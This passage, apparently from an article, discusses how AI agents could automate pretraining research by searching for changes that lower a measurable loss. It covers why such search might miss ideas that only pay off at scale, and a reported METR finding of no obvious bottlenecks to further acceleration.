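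Pretraining suits this kind of search because a program can calculate the loss. An AI agent can propose a change, train a small model and see at once whether the loss went down, much as it can submit a proof to a checker. It could find a better optimiser or text mixture this way, and perhaps a new architecture. It is less likely to find brain-like learning. A system that learns from its own experience over months might predict text no better than existing models do, in which case a search that keeps only what lowers the loss would discard it.

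The need for large experiments could also slow the search. An idea whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, might look unremarkable in any test small enough for an agent to repeat thousands of times. AI can think of more ideas and write the code faster, but a big training run still takes as many chips and weeks as before, unless the new ideas reduce those requirements. METR looked for bottlenecks of this sort at Anthropic and, by Lorica's account, found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.
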